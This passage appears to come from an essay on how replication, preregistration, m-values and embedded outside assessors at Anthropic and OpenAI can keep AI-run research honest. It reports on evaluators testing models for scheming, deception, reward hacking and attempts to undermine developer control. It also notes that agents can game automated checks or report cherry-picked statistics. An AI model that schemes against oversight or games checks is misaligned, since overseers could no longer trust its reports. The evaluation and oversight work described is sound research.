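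An independent replication collects new data. In 2015 a group of 270 psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. That result did more to persuade psychologists that something was wrong than decades of complaints about p-values had.

Agents can make replication routine, but a second copy of the same model is a poor replicator, and a different model may not be much better. A 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

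The information a replicator receives probably matters more than which model it is. An agent given the 500 prompts from the honesty experiment will confirm the 81%, but one given only the claim "this training makes chatbots more honest" has to work out for itself what honesty would look like. If five agents and two people each do this separately, at least one of them may well include a test case in which the user is right.

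### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

An outsider who sees only the finished report can't know what the developer tried and dropped, or whether the test was good. Testing the finished model doesn't solve this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, wanted assessors to have the same access as employees.

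Anthropic agreed to something close to this in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like" access and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

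METR's earlier terms were weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change.

Even a review on paper may prompt changes. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on catastrophic risk from models that automate research. METR also issued an updated review and said it expected the public version of the report to change along the lines the update anticipated.

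Redactions limit how well readers can check METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic said it made its many redactions to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the questions where a second opinion would be most useful.

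In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Transluce's task is the one that bears most directly on ritual, because it will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

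- Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including the models' written reasoning, and with a selection of OpenAI's tests and past transcripts.
- They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
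- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce itself writes that this is not comparable to employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used this right to say that OpenAI narrowed the pilot and that it might therefore be unable to reach a definite finding, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited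 Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December.

Without that disclosure, a report of no sign of scheming would look like evidence of safety, when the assessors might only have lacked the access to find any. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious limit for automated research, since the agents doing the research may well be internal models.

### When a safeguard becomes a ritual

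The significance test was meant to stop researchers from mistaking luck for a discovery, but it became a ritual once journals and universities required it from everyone. Preregistration may be becoming a ritual too. In 2024 Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 psychology papers that contained preregistered studies with 193 similar papers that didn't. The first group had larger samples, but its share of positive results was not detectably lower. Registered Reports do have far fewer positive results, perhaps because reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still change it.

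The m-value could quickly become a ritual. Miao and colleagues already use 0.05 as their main cut-off, the number Fisher's tables made famous. On the immigration question, results pass that cut-off if their ratio of estimate to standard error is between −5.3 and 2.9. An agent could therefore report a ratio of −5 to support a negative answer or 2.8 to support a positive one, and either result would be statistically significant with an acceptable m-value. Readers would need to look at the whole distribution, not just check whether m is above 0.05, to see that the data don't settle the question.

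Agents are likely to make this worse, because they are good at passing automated checks. They can write a tidy plan, a long specification curve and a paragraph on limitations for every experiment, whether or not anyone has thought about the proxy. A safeguard that hardly ever stops anything would be a warning sign. If a laboratory reviews 5,000 registered plans and sends none back, the review has probably become a formality.

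The best protection is to test the safeguards themselves on cases where somebody knows the right answer, and to do it without warning. This is possible for nearly all of them:

| Safeguard | How to score it against known truth |
|---|---|
| Registration | Give agents data with no real effect, require a plan from half of them, and count the false findings in each half |
| Reusable holdout | Compare its scores with scores on data that someone collects afterwards |
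| m-value | Tell some agents to hunt for a chosen answer, and check whether their reports get smaller m-values than honest ones |
| Review | Plant errors and count how many the reviewers find |
| Replication by another model | Include some finished projects whose conclusions are known to be false |
| Outside assessors | Give them one model that someone has secretly trained to misbehave and one that is normal |
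| Overall safety assessment | No complete test exists, because nobody knows the right answer for a new model |

For the last row, Bowkis and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, which is to test how well agents predict sets of interdependent events whose outcomes are already known. An agent that treats ten related forecasts as independent would do badly and would probably make the same mistake with ten related safety studies. But an agent could forecast elections or the weather well and still not notice that ten alignment papers rest on the same assumption about how models behave.
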